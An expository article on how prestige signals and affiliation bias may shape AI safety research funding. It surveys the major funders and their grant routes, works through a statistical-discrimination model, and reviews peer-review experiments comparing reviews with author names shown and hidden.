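# Prestige signals and affiliation bias in the funding of AI safety research

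## Who funds AI safety research, and what counts as a prestige signal

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of it themselves, and philanthropic funders and a few government programmes fund much of the rest through grants. Grantmakers often have to decide long before anyone can tell whether the work will succeed, so they read the proposal and also look at where the applicant works or studied, where they have published and who vouches for them.

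A prestige signal is a visible fact about a person or group, such as a famous name or a well-known employer, that evaluators take as a sign of quality. It may be good evidence, but it can also lead evaluators to rate the same work higher or lower depending on whose name is on it.

### The research that funders pay for

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) describes it as "making sure AI acts as intended". Funders define it more broadly than that phrase suggests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. Under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project qualifies if it helps to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, or to stop systems from carrying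 out dangerous actions they attempt. A researcher who builds monitors to catch a misbehaving model could therefore apply, even though a monitor does not change what the model is trying to do.

"Verification" refers to two largely unrelated fields. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a piece of software or an AI system has a stated property. Its tools include Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A pending offer on Manifund, a funding platform for AI safety projects, would provide $15,000 for formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean. Treaty verification means checking that the parties to an agreement about AI are keeping it, for instance that nobody is secretly training a larger model than the agreement allows. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, listed "agreement verification technology" among the projects it wants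 someone to start in a May 2026 hiring post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A logician who could judge the Lean proposal might not know whether someone could fool a sensor on a data-centre chip.

### Names, employers, universities, venues and endorsers

The plainest prestige signal is a famous name. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman holds the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and the approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving does not explain how much the medal counted, but it probably counted for something, since an institute that wants to attract mathematicians gains from a founder they admire.

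Employers can also serve as prestige signals. When Manifund (2025) announced its 2025 regrantors, who each receive a budget for making grants, it gave each a single line with a name and affiliation, such as Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Joel Becker of METR. Nine of the ten were listed with an organisation and one as "Independent". A donor who has never heard of Becker but trusts METR, which evaluates AI models, may treat his affiliation as useful information about him.

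Researchers who study peer review need a measure of university prestige that they can apply to thousands of papers. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of conference review, codes a paper as prestigious when at least one author belongs to a top-25 computer-science institution. Closer to AI safety, a commenter under Coefficient Giving's hiring post pointed out that the four grantmakers it had recruited straight from university all went to Harvard or Oxford. This is a single forum comment, and it concerns who evaluates proposals rather than who wins grants.

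Evaluators who judge a paper by its venue rely on an earlier judgment by other reviewers. Frachtenberg and McConville (2022), in *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, report that in 2017 the computer-systems conference SOSP accepted 17% of its submissions, while HCW, with only 15 submissions, accepted 47%. An evaluator who sees SOSP on a CV relies on that selectivity. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) raises the worry that if a high-status journal excludes scholars for reasons other than merit, anyone who treats its ranking as a mark of credibility repeats the exclusion.

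The last signal is an endorsement. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, received early public comments on Manifund from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS. Manifund infers that the comments "likely helped" Timaeus raise more money from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it does so in a post that makes the case for its own programme.

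Whether reviewers appear to favour famous authors depends partly on how a study measures fame. Frachtenberg and McConville compared 2,439 accepted papers from 56 computer-systems conferences, some with single-blind review, where reviewers can see who wrote a paper, and some with double-blind review, where they cannot. The most prominent author on each paper had more past publications on average at the single-blind conferences (272 against 231) but more citations per paper at the double-blind ones (45.5 against 34.2). Both differences were statistically significant.

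None of these facts is a bias in itself. Evaluators show prestige bias when an author's standing changes their judgement of the same work by more than what that standing predicts can justify. Affiliation bias is prestige bias that comes from the institution or network a person belongs to. *Affiliation bias*, an entry in the online reference work Catalog of Bias, draws the same line. Prestigious institutions may on average produce better research because they have more money, training and collaborators, so an evaluator who allows for that is biased only if the affiliation moves the judgement further than real differences in quality would.

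*Prestige over merit* (2025) adds a distinction from the peer review literature between evaluators who favor high-status people and those who favor people similar to themselves. This distinction can be hard to apply in a field as small as AI safety. A grantmaker who backs a former colleague from a respected laboratory may be influenced by the laboratory's prestige, their shared background, or years of watching that colleague work.

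### Four routes from donor to researcher

In an invited grant, the funder seeks out the grantee. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November 2026, notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research instead of through applications. Astralis, a foundation that planned to move about $100 million in 2026, takes no unsolicited requests. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit with plans of the same size, accepts emails but does not answer most proposals. According to its hiring post, Coefficient Giving is putting more effort into identifying gaps in the field, headhunting founders and helping them start organisations, and this shift forced the team to close one of its calls for proposals. Any influence prestige has on invited grants can come before a proposal exists, when the funder decides whom to contact.

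In an open call, the funder publishes what it wants and anyone eligible may apply. The Alignment Project's call offered up to £1 million per award from a fund of more than £27 million. It drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI, which shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Other funders accept applications all year. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, gives "rapid grants" of up to $20,000. Its application takes about 15 minutes, and it replies in five days on average.

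In regranting, a donor gives a budget to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who decide which grants to make. Manifund's 2025 regrantors each had at least $100,000, mostly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar but larger program, in which around 40 "Speculators" hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, about $20 million together, for fast grants outside its main rounds.

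On public platforms such as Manifund and grantmaking.ai, anyone can post a project, and others can publicly comment on it and fund it. Grantmaking.ai is a newer initiative within Manifund, and its first round distributed $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications.

The routes overlap a good deal. Manifund is a public platform that also hosts regrantors, and Coefficient Giving runs several open calls alongside its invited grants.

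### How large the funders are

The amounts below come from Manifund's bulletin, whose compiler describes them as often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | 2025: public grant lists. 2026: the funder's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2025: a staff member's "over $60M". 2026: a target from a hiring page no longer online |
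| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Published totals; the 2026 figure covers the main round only |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025: announced programme. 2026: Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 2025: under $10,000, rounded down. 2026: ten months' giving, scaled up |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2025: platform data. 2026: ten months' giving, scaled up |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | 2025: recorded grants. 2026: an estimate from the money its predecessor had left |

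All the 2026 figures are estimates, though SFF's is close to settled. Some have changed since an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which listed Longview at $350 million, SFF at $30 million and BlueDot at $4 million. The 2025 figures are also uncertain in places. The bulletin gives $409 million for Coefficient Giving by adding up two whole funds, while Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. SFF's 2025 total includes other causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at 86%, which would be about $30 million. The $1 billion in Coefficient Giving's row is for AI in 2026, whereas the "over $1 billion" in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is its giving to all causes in 2025.

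Manifund is tiny beside Coefficient Giving, even allowing for large errors in the figures. Its $6 million in 2025 was about 1.5% of Coefficient Giving's $409 million. Both are growing, but Coefficient Giving is growing much faster, so Manifund's expected $8 million in 2026 is only about 0.8% of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. Of Manifund's $6 million in 2025, $1.75 million came not from its own regrantors and small donors but from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate multi-donor fund that made some of its grants through the platform.

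A researcher looking for a first grant is far more likely to encounter small funders than their share of the money would suggest, because they make many of the grants. Manifund's users funded 144 projects in 2025, at about $41,000 each, compared with 232 public grants from Coefficient Giving averaging about $1.8 million. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000.

### Why evaluators lean on signals

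Very few people work full time on these grants. The bulletin counts 43 Coefficient Giving grant staff on AI-focused teams, which at $1 billion a year is about $23 million per person. The Transformative AI Fund has one full-time employee. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and told applicants for grantmaking jobs that they would likely direct over $30 million in their first year.

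Under the hiring post, a commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF disputed that careful evaluation has to be so scarce. SFF brings in temporary evaluators who spend a month or two investigating and then move millions of dollars, on the common-sense view that certain organisations seem good and lack money. The commenter argued that either this works, in which case Coefficient Giving could do it too, or SFF is doing harm. Coefficient Giving's side answered that SFF responds to applications, whereas finding a gap and a founder takes far more time, and that its own staff sometimes hold private information that makes them doubt a grantee. The objection has force, but it does not remove the need for signals, because a judgement that an organisation seems good after a month of part-time looking is bound to rest partly on its reputation.

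Funders receive far more applications than they can support, and a familiar name is one of the easier ways for evaluators to feel comfortable with an application they lack time to study. The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of applicants and grantmaking.ai under 6%. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page lists three reviewers for the round, or nearly 200 applications each. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which covers a programme not limited to AI safety, reports 42 grants from 654 applications and explains that some good ideas lost out because the evaluators could not study them in enough depth to feel comfortable.

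The hardest problem for funders is that early-stage safety work has no agreed measure of success. A computer can check a finished Lean proof, but that doesn't help a funder predict whether the applicant will find one or whether the theorem will matter for safety. So evaluators judge the person along with the plan. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the value of a project from the fit of the applicant, and its questions about fit cover competence, references and how strongly past colleagues endorse the applicant. AISI scored "team capability" alongside feasibility and innovation. The grantmaking.ai round welcomed exploratory work "justified by prior accomplishments", and Manifund advises regrantors to "Fund people, not projects", a rule taken from startup investing.

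Grantmakers often use follow-on funding, meaning later money from other funders, as evidence that an early grant was good, so even retrospective judgments depend on other people's opinions. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) offers Timaeus as proof that its programme works. Timaeus got started with $143,000 from four named people in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving presents Resolution as a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, so it is unclear how much the $160 million reflects on the original $143,000.

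New donors may rely on prestige signals even more heavily. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has gone public since October, and some of its staff will soon have large sums to give away but little experience of giving. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* advises charities to become "legibly excellent" to such donors, which in practice means winning high ratings from evaluators the donors already trust. One person replied that, as a norm, this amounts to telling newcomers to prove themselves to the existing gatekeepers and hope. The post's writer, who runs a donor advisory, conceded that the approach leaves many fundraisers without access, but still thought cold emails would not help them.

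## When a prestige signal is information and when it is bias

An evaluator who cannot fully judge a proposal from its text can draw on both the impression it makes and what they know about applicants of that kind. Economists have a standard model for combining the two, which they have used mostly to study hiring. It shows how much weight a name deserves, and therefore when an evaluator gives it too much.

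### Combining a reading with a reputation

Suppose every proposal has a true quality that nobody can observe when the decision is due. The evaluator studies the proposal and forms an impression of its quality, the "reading". Readings are right on average but noisy, because an evaluator who is tired or comes from a neighbouring field may rate a good proposal too low or a weak one too high. The evaluator also has a belief about the average quality of applicants from the same group, such as everyone from a top-25 university. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

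estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × group average

w = quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

Quality variance measures how much applicants within a group differ in quality, and noise variance measures how far readings scatter around an applicant's true quality. The formula holds strictly when quality and noise both follow bell curves. The noisier the reading, the more weight the group average gets in the estimate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for an employer judging a job candidate from an interview or test.

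If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, w is 0.5. Suppose two applicants each get a reading of 1.0, but one comes from a prestigious group with an average quality of 0.5 and the other from a group with an average of 0. The prestigious applicant's estimate is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the other applicant's is 0.5. If the funder supports everything above 0.6, only the prestigious applicant gets a grant, even though the evaluator thought equally well of the two proposals.

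If the evaluator spends longer on each proposal, or asks a specialist, and the noise variance falls to 0.25, the weight on the reading rises to 0.8. The estimates become 0.9 and 0.8, and both applicants get funded. The table shows the other changes.

| | Prestigious group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise variance 1** | | |
| Estimate after a reading of 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reading needed to reach the 0.6 bar | 0.70 | 1.20 |
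| Chance of a grant for an applicant of true quality 1.0 | 62% | 42% |
| **Noise variance 0.25** | | |
| Estimate after a reading of 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reading needed to reach the 0.6 bar | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a grant for an applicant of true quality 1.0 | 77% | 69% |

Closer reading reduces the role of prestige even if no one disapproves of it. It also takes staff time, which funders of AI safety research say they lack.

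Prestige can matter even when two groups are equally good on average, if evaluators find one of them harder to read. Say both averages are 0, but readings of people from unfamiliar places have a noise variance of 3 instead of 1. The weight on those readings drops to 0.25, and an unfamiliar applicant needs a reading of 2.4 to reach the bar, while a familiar one needs 1.2. Bohren and colleagues point out that this hurts the hard-to-read group only when the bar is above the group's average. When the bar is below the average, the evaluator would accept an unknown person by default, so noise helps the group. For a funder that turns down more than nine in ten applicants, the bar is almost certainly above the average.

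### Wrong averages and lower bars

An evaluator who uses the correct group averages in this formula practises accurate statistical discrimination. "Discrimination" here means only that two people with the same reading get different estimates because of their groups. This practice is not prestige bias as defined earlier, because the evaluator gives standing exactly as much weight as its predictive value justifies.

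Inaccurate statistical discrimination uses the same calculation with a wrong group average. Suppose the prestigious group's true average is 0.2, but the evaluator believes it is 0.5. After a reading of 1.0, the correct estimate for the prestigious applicant is 0.6, which just reaches the bar, but the evaluator's estimate is 0.75. The evaluator therefore places this applicant 0.25 above the other one, and of that gap 0.10 is information and 0.15, or 60%, is error. The evaluator also funds prestigious applicants with readings between 0.7 and 1.0 who should have been rejected, which raises the share of that group with grants from 29% to 36%. Closer reading reduces the error here too, from 0.15 to 0.06 when the noise variance is 0.25.

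Such mistakes are easy to make because the average that matters is the one among applicants. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who is right about two social groups as a whole but does not know that the applicants from one of them are unusually strong. Similarly, a funder may be right that researchers at famous universities are better on average than researchers elsewhere. But if the best researchers at famous universities already have money and don't apply, the gap among applicants will be smaller than the funder expects.

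Favouritism means setting a lower bar for one group regardless of beliefs about its quality, perhaps out of loyalty or because its members are pleasant to be associated with. (Economists usually study the reverse, a higher bar for a disliked group, and call it taste-based discrimination.) Suppose one evaluator knows that the prestigious group's true average is 0.2 but accepts an estimate of 0.45 for its members, while requiring 0.6 for everyone else. Another evaluator believes the group's average is 0.5 and requires an estimate of 0.6 for all applicants. Both fund prestigious applicants with readings above 0.7 and make the same decisions about everyone else, so data on who got funded cannot distinguish between them.

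Bohren and colleagues showed how to separate mistaken beliefs from prejudice in an online hiring experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw profiles of them that listed details such as nationality, age and favourite drinks, and named the most they would pay to hire each person. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, though Americans did no worse on the questions. A researcher who assumed that employers had accurate beliefs would have had to attribute this to prejudice against Americans. But Bohren and colleagues asked the employers what they expected, and found that they wrongly thought Americans would do much worse. After seeing the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the right direction, which they would have had little reason to do if they were merely rationalising a dislike. Researchers rarely check whether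 beliefs are accurate. Of 105 papers in leading economics journals that tested for discrimination between 1990 and 2018, Bohren and colleagues found seven that did so.

### Counting the same prestige twice

Even with correct averages, an evaluator can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a reviewer knows who the applicants are, adjusts correctly for prestige and reports estimates of 0.75 and 0.5. If a panel mistakes these for unadjusted readings and adjusts for prestige again, they become 0.625 and 0.25. The gap between two applicants whose original readings were equal has grown from 0.25 to 0.375 without any new evidence. The same error occurs when a university's name helps a researcher get published and an evaluator then gives credit for both the publications and the university. The university deserves separate credit only for what it predicts beyond the publications.

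Double counting does most harm when the earlier judgement was itself unfair. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) measured this in hiring, with groups defined by race and gender instead of prestige. The researchers sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one earlier job, the gap was only 4 points. But that comparison leaves out white applicants' greater chance of having got the earlier job, which raised the chance of a callback by 10 points on average. With this included, discrimination in the first round accounted for about half of the total disparity in the second.

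Their other experiment tested recommendation letters, which are closer to what a grantmaker sees. A language model wrote letters from fictitious résumés bearing male or female names, and the letters differed in wording. Hiring managers assigned 21% higher wages to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the researchers gave the women the men's letters, the gap shrank and was no longer significant. The unfairness came from the letters, since the managers treated the women fairly given what they read. A grantmaker who relies on references could unknowingly pass on the same kind of bias.

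### Why accurate signals can still be unfair

In the table above, two applicants have the same true quality of 1.0 and the evaluator is right about both groups, yet one applicant has a 62% chance of a grant and the other has 42%. The formula minimises the evaluator's average error across all applicants by pulling each estimate towards the group average. This disadvantages the best people in the lower group, who can avoid it only if their quality becomes easier to judge. Whether a funder should accept this is a moral question that the model cannot settle. Conferences with double-blind review have in effect rejected it, since they hide authors' names whether or not the names are informative.

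Funding can also keep a prestige signal accurate. With the original averages of 0.5 and 0, the funder supports 44% of prestigious applicants and 20% of the others. Suppose a grant raises the quality of a recipient's next proposal by 0.3, because the money buys time and collaborators. The group averages then rise by about 0.13 and 0.06, and the gap widens from 0.5 to 0.57. In the next round, the evaluator is right to give prestige a little more weight. This is an example of what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which people who already have recognition or funding receive more of it for comparable work.

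A funder that underrates outsiders may keep doing so because it mostly learns about the people it funds. When it turns outsiders down, it sees few of the successes that would change its mind. Outsiders who expect to be underrated may also stop applying, which leaves the funder with even less evidence.

### How the outcome test works, and how it misleads

Decisions alone cannot show whether an evaluator is biased, so researchers use outcome tests, which compare how well borderline accepted cases from different groups later perform. If a funder held outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders it barely accepted should outperform the insiders it barely accepted.

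In the running example, an evaluator with correct beliefs and one bar funds borderline applicants whose expected quality is 0.6 in both groups. The outcome test finds no difference between the groups, so accurate statistical discrimination passes by design. The evaluator who wrongly believes that the prestigious average is 0.5, when it is 0.2, funds borderline prestigious applicants whose true expected quality is 0.45, against 0.6 for the others. The test detects this difference, but it would detect favouritism in the same way. An outcome test can therefore show that the bars differ in practice, but not why.

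The test goes wrong when researchers use all the accepted cases instead of only the borderline ones. In the earlier example of an evaluator who makes no mistakes, the funded members of the prestigious group have an average quality of 1.13, compared with 0.99 for the others, because more of the prestigious group sits far above the bar. Someone comparing those averages would conclude that the funder had held prestigious applicants to a higher standard, although everyone faced the same bar of 0.6. This is the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that it produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

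Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a partial remedy that does not require finding the borderline cases. They infer discrimination against a group only if evaluators accept its members less often and the accepted members perform better than those accepted from the other group. Either comparison alone can mislead, but Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one must be correct if a group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as expected quality increases. Under that condition, the conclusion is safe when both comparisons agree. In the example with the mistaken belief, both indicate discrimination against outsiders, since the funder accepts 20% of them against 36% of the prestigious group, and the funded outsiders average 0.99 against 0.93.

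The condition can fail if evaluators find one group much easier to judge than the other. Gaebler and Goel construct a case in which a bank applies one standard to everybody. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. Their test would wrongly indicate that the bank is biased. They expect the condition to hold roughly in lending, education and policing. It is more doubtful in research funding, since evaluators may understand some applicants' work much better than others'.

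Comparing grantees' outcomes can also miss bias if prestige affects the outcome being measured. Suppose that fame adds 0.15 to the measured outcome, because well-known people get more citations or better job offers for work of the same quality. The mistaken evaluator's borderline prestigious grantees have a true quality of 0.45 but now score 0.6, the same as the outsiders, so the data no longer show the bias. Follow-on funding has the same problem if later funders are impressed by the same names.

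*Bias at the Borderline* applies a version of the combined test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that also publishes its rejected submissions, which lets researchers follow the papers that were turned away. When reviewers' scores leave a paper near the line, an organiser called an area chair decides. The study covers 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025. Even among these papers, the chance of acceptance ranged from 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution less often than other papers, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other.

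That gap is weak evidence on its own, because randomly shuffling the prestige labels often produced one as large. In the 2026 submissions, which the researchers had set aside in advance as a test, the gap was 2.8 points, and random shuffling rarely matched it. ICLR review is double-blind, but authors may post their papers publicly before the decision. The penalty was 3.4 points for papers posted early and 0.2 for the others. This comparison was outside the main planned analysis, and authors choose whether to post, so it is only suggestive.

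If area chairs had held less prestigious papers to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should have done better afterwards than the more prestigious ones. They did slightly worse, receiving about 0.07 standard deviations fewer citations, and the rejected ones did worse too. So the study found no sign of a higher standard. The area chairs may have been using prestige as an accurate guide to quality, which the test cannot detect. Or prestige may have brought the more prestigious papers extra citations, hiding a real bias. The researchers adjusted for how widely authors had been cited before, which helps but may not remove the whole advantage. There is also some evidence that what happens after rejection depends on prestige. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those without a top-25 author ended up in lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions would predict.

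### Economics editors and prominent authors

*What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020) complicates the common suspicion that editors are too kind to famous authors. It matches anonymised submissions at four leading economics journals to their later citations. The benchmark is an editor who wants only to publish the best papers, with citations as an unbiased measure of quality. Real editors came close to this in some ways. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely.

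Among papers with the same referee recommendations and the same outcome, published or not, those by highly published authors got more citations. As an outcome test, this suggests that editors and referees were too hard on prominent authors. In the model, a prominent name carried information beyond the referees' readings, and the editors gave it too little weight. An editor who cared only about future citations would have accepted more of these authors' papers despite lukewarm reports.

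Alternatively, economists may cite well-known colleagues more for work of the same quality. Card and DellaVigna allow for both explanations in their fuller model, where editors may set different quality thresholds for different papers and citations may systematically overstate or understate quality. We can't tell which explanation is right from citation counts alone. The result doesn't rule out favouritism towards prominent authors, but it makes favouritism harder to argue for. If editors were accepting weaker papers by famous people, fame must have attracted enough extra citations to more than offset the weakness.

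Their finding about referees is easier to interpret. Recommendations from highly published referees were no better at predicting citations than those from other referees, yet editors gave them significantly more weight. The fame problem mostly doesn't arise here, because readers of a journal don't normally know who refereed a paper, so a referee's reputation cannot attract citations to it. On this evidence, the editors were relying on a prestige signal that added no information about future citations. This fits the definition of prestige bias, although it favored the referee rather than the author. The editors may have had other reasons, such as keeping eminent referees willing to review, or believing that these referees notice merits that citations don't reflect.

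These are economics journals, and AI safety grantmakers may be better or worse at weighing advice. Giving extra weight to a famous endorser is the same mistake only if famous endorsers are no better than others at picking projects. Finding that out would take a record of what each endorser recommended and how those projects turned out.

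## Does seeing the author's name change a reviewer's score?

Journals and conferences can test the effect of a name directly by sending the same paper to some reviewers with the authors shown and to others with the authors hidden. Researchers have run such experiments in economics, medicine, finance, neuroscience and computer science. Others have compared a conference's records from before and after it began hiding names. All of this evidence comes from journals and conferences, not from AI safety funders.

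An experiment of this kind can show that seeing an author's name changes a reviewer's score, but not whether the name was useful evidence. The few studies that also tracked what happened to the papers can provide more evidence on whether the names helped reviewers judge them.

### One paper under several names

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them 18 to 32 months earlier. The papers came from prestigious American psychology departments, but Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Three of the 38 editors and reviewers spotted a resubmission, which left nine papers for full review. The journals rejected eight of them. *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (Snodgrass, 2006), a survey of research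 on blind review, notes that the reviewers often cited serious flaws in the methods.

Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names, so nobody knows how many of those would also have been rejected. Selective journals reject most of what they receive. If every paper had an 80% chance of rejection whatever its quality, at least eight out of nine would be rejected 44% of the time. Peters and Ceci argued that chance could not explain why the new reviewers were almost unanimously against the papers when the original ones had presumably been almost unanimously in favour. But the findings may also have looked less new two years later. In an earlier experiment, which Snodgrass also describes, Mahoney and colleagues (1978) sent manuscripts to 68 volunteer reviewers from two psychology journals. Half of the manuscripts were supposedly from a prestigious university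 and half from a little-known college, but the institution made no significant difference on any measure.

With the help of an orthopaedics journal, Okike and colleagues (2016) wrote a fake paper about communication training in the operating room and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. The journal sent it to 256 reviewers, some of whom could see the names, and 119 completed a review. Those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) converted this and other results to odds so that they could compare them. They estimated that the surgeons' names multiplied the odds of a favourable verdict by about 3.1, which would raise a 25% chance to 51%. The result rests on a single invented paper, and more than half of the reviewers never sent in a report.

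*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real paper by two authors of very different standing. Vernon Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, showing some only Smith's name as corresponding author, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

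The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation had named no one, since the name could not have influenced their decision to take part. They made these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 10% |

Seeing Smith's name also led reviewers to give the paper higher marks on all six questions the journal asks, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

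Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation, as they would at most journals that show authors to reviewers. Among people who answered, 39% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named no author and 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it rated it less harshly than those who found out afterwards. This made up for part of the novice's disadvantage, and the remaining gap between the paper under Inoua's name and the anonymous one was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained highly significant.

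The experiment tested only one paper at one journal, and it compared two co-authors who were about as far apart in standing as co-authors can be. The reviewers also had to agree to take part in a study of peer review, although they did not know what it was testing. The results also don't separate information from bias, because reviewers who know nothing else may reasonably expect a better paper from Smith than from a stranger. But if they were using the name only to fill in what they could not judge, they had no good reason to raise their marks for the figures, which they could see for themselves.

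### Real submissions with the names shown or hidden

Experiments on a single manuscript leave open how much names matter across papers in general. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, studied this at the *American Economic Review*. For two years the journal hid author names on every other submission, in an experiment that covered 1,498 papers in all. Referees were more critical when they didn't know who the author was, and acceptance rates were lower. Among papers by men, for example, the journal accepted 15% with names shown and 11% with names hidden.

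According to Blank's own summary, authors at near-top universities and those outside academia did worse when their names were hidden. Hiding the name made little difference to authors at the top universities or at colleges and low-ranked universities. Snodgrass reports that the acceptance rate for some of the affected groups fell by more than 7 percentage points, a large drop at a journal that accepts so few papers. Later papers often summarise the result less precisely, saying that authors at "mid-tier" institutions gained from having their names shown.

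The computer-science conference WSDM ran a similar test in 2017. Its organisers randomly split the reviewers into two halves and assigned each of the 500 papers two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Tomkins and colleagues estimated the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance, after allowing for the scores the blind reviewers gave the same paper. A famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications, multiplied those odds by 1.63. An author from one of the top 50 universities multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. If a reviewer would otherwise have a 25% chance of recommending a paper, that chance would rise to about 35% with a famous author or a top university, and 41% with one of the four companies.

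The bidding process could have inflated these numbers. Reviewers at WSDM bid for the papers they want to review. Those who could see names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who couldn't, and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. So some reviewers may have picked a paper because they already admired the author's work.

The other difficulty is that blind reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. The scores from each paper's two blind reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, these scores will capture only part of the difference, and the rest will look like an effect of fame. Tomkins and colleagues also found that, once all the reviewers could see the names and discuss the papers, those who had been blind changed their scores about as often as the rest, and by similar amounts. Perhaps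 a name matters less once a reviewer has committed to a judgement, though there were only 73 changes to compare.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the bidding problem by assigning submissions to reviewers at random. At Cosyne, a neuroscience conference, Uchida randomly chose which of 245 reviewers would see names, then assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw names and two who did not. On a ten-point scale, reviewers who saw names rated applicants from top-20 universities 0.79 points above applicants from lower-ranked ones, compared with 0.54 points for blind reviewers. Names therefore accounted for at most about a third of the gap, and the rest came from the text of the submissions. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

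Career stage had a clearer effect. Reviewers who saw names rated students 0.53 points below more senior applicants, compared with 0.18 points below for blind reviewers. Students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in if the conference had used only the scores given with names shown, but the difference would have been about 1 point with only the blind scores. The change in students' scores has a p-value of 0.07 after adjusting for the number of traits tested, so it is only suggestive.

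Five years later, Uchida counted the papers' citations and publications. Blind scores predicted both as well as scores given with names shown. Reviewers who didn't see names would have chosen papers about as good as reviewers who saw them, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. If names gave reviewers useful information about quality, hiding them should have led to worse choices.

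Uchida also ran a second experiment at the same conference, in which reviewers predicted how each paper would fare. Wrong beliefs about quality explained some of the students' disadvantage, but reviewers' expectations about other things, especially how good the talk would be, explained more. Neither explained the advantage of top universities. Uchida regards the unexplained part as consistent with a plain preference for top-ranked institutions, which would be favouritism as defined earlier. But the unexplained part is only what remains after the model accounts for the beliefs it includes, so it could also come from something reviewers weren't asked about.

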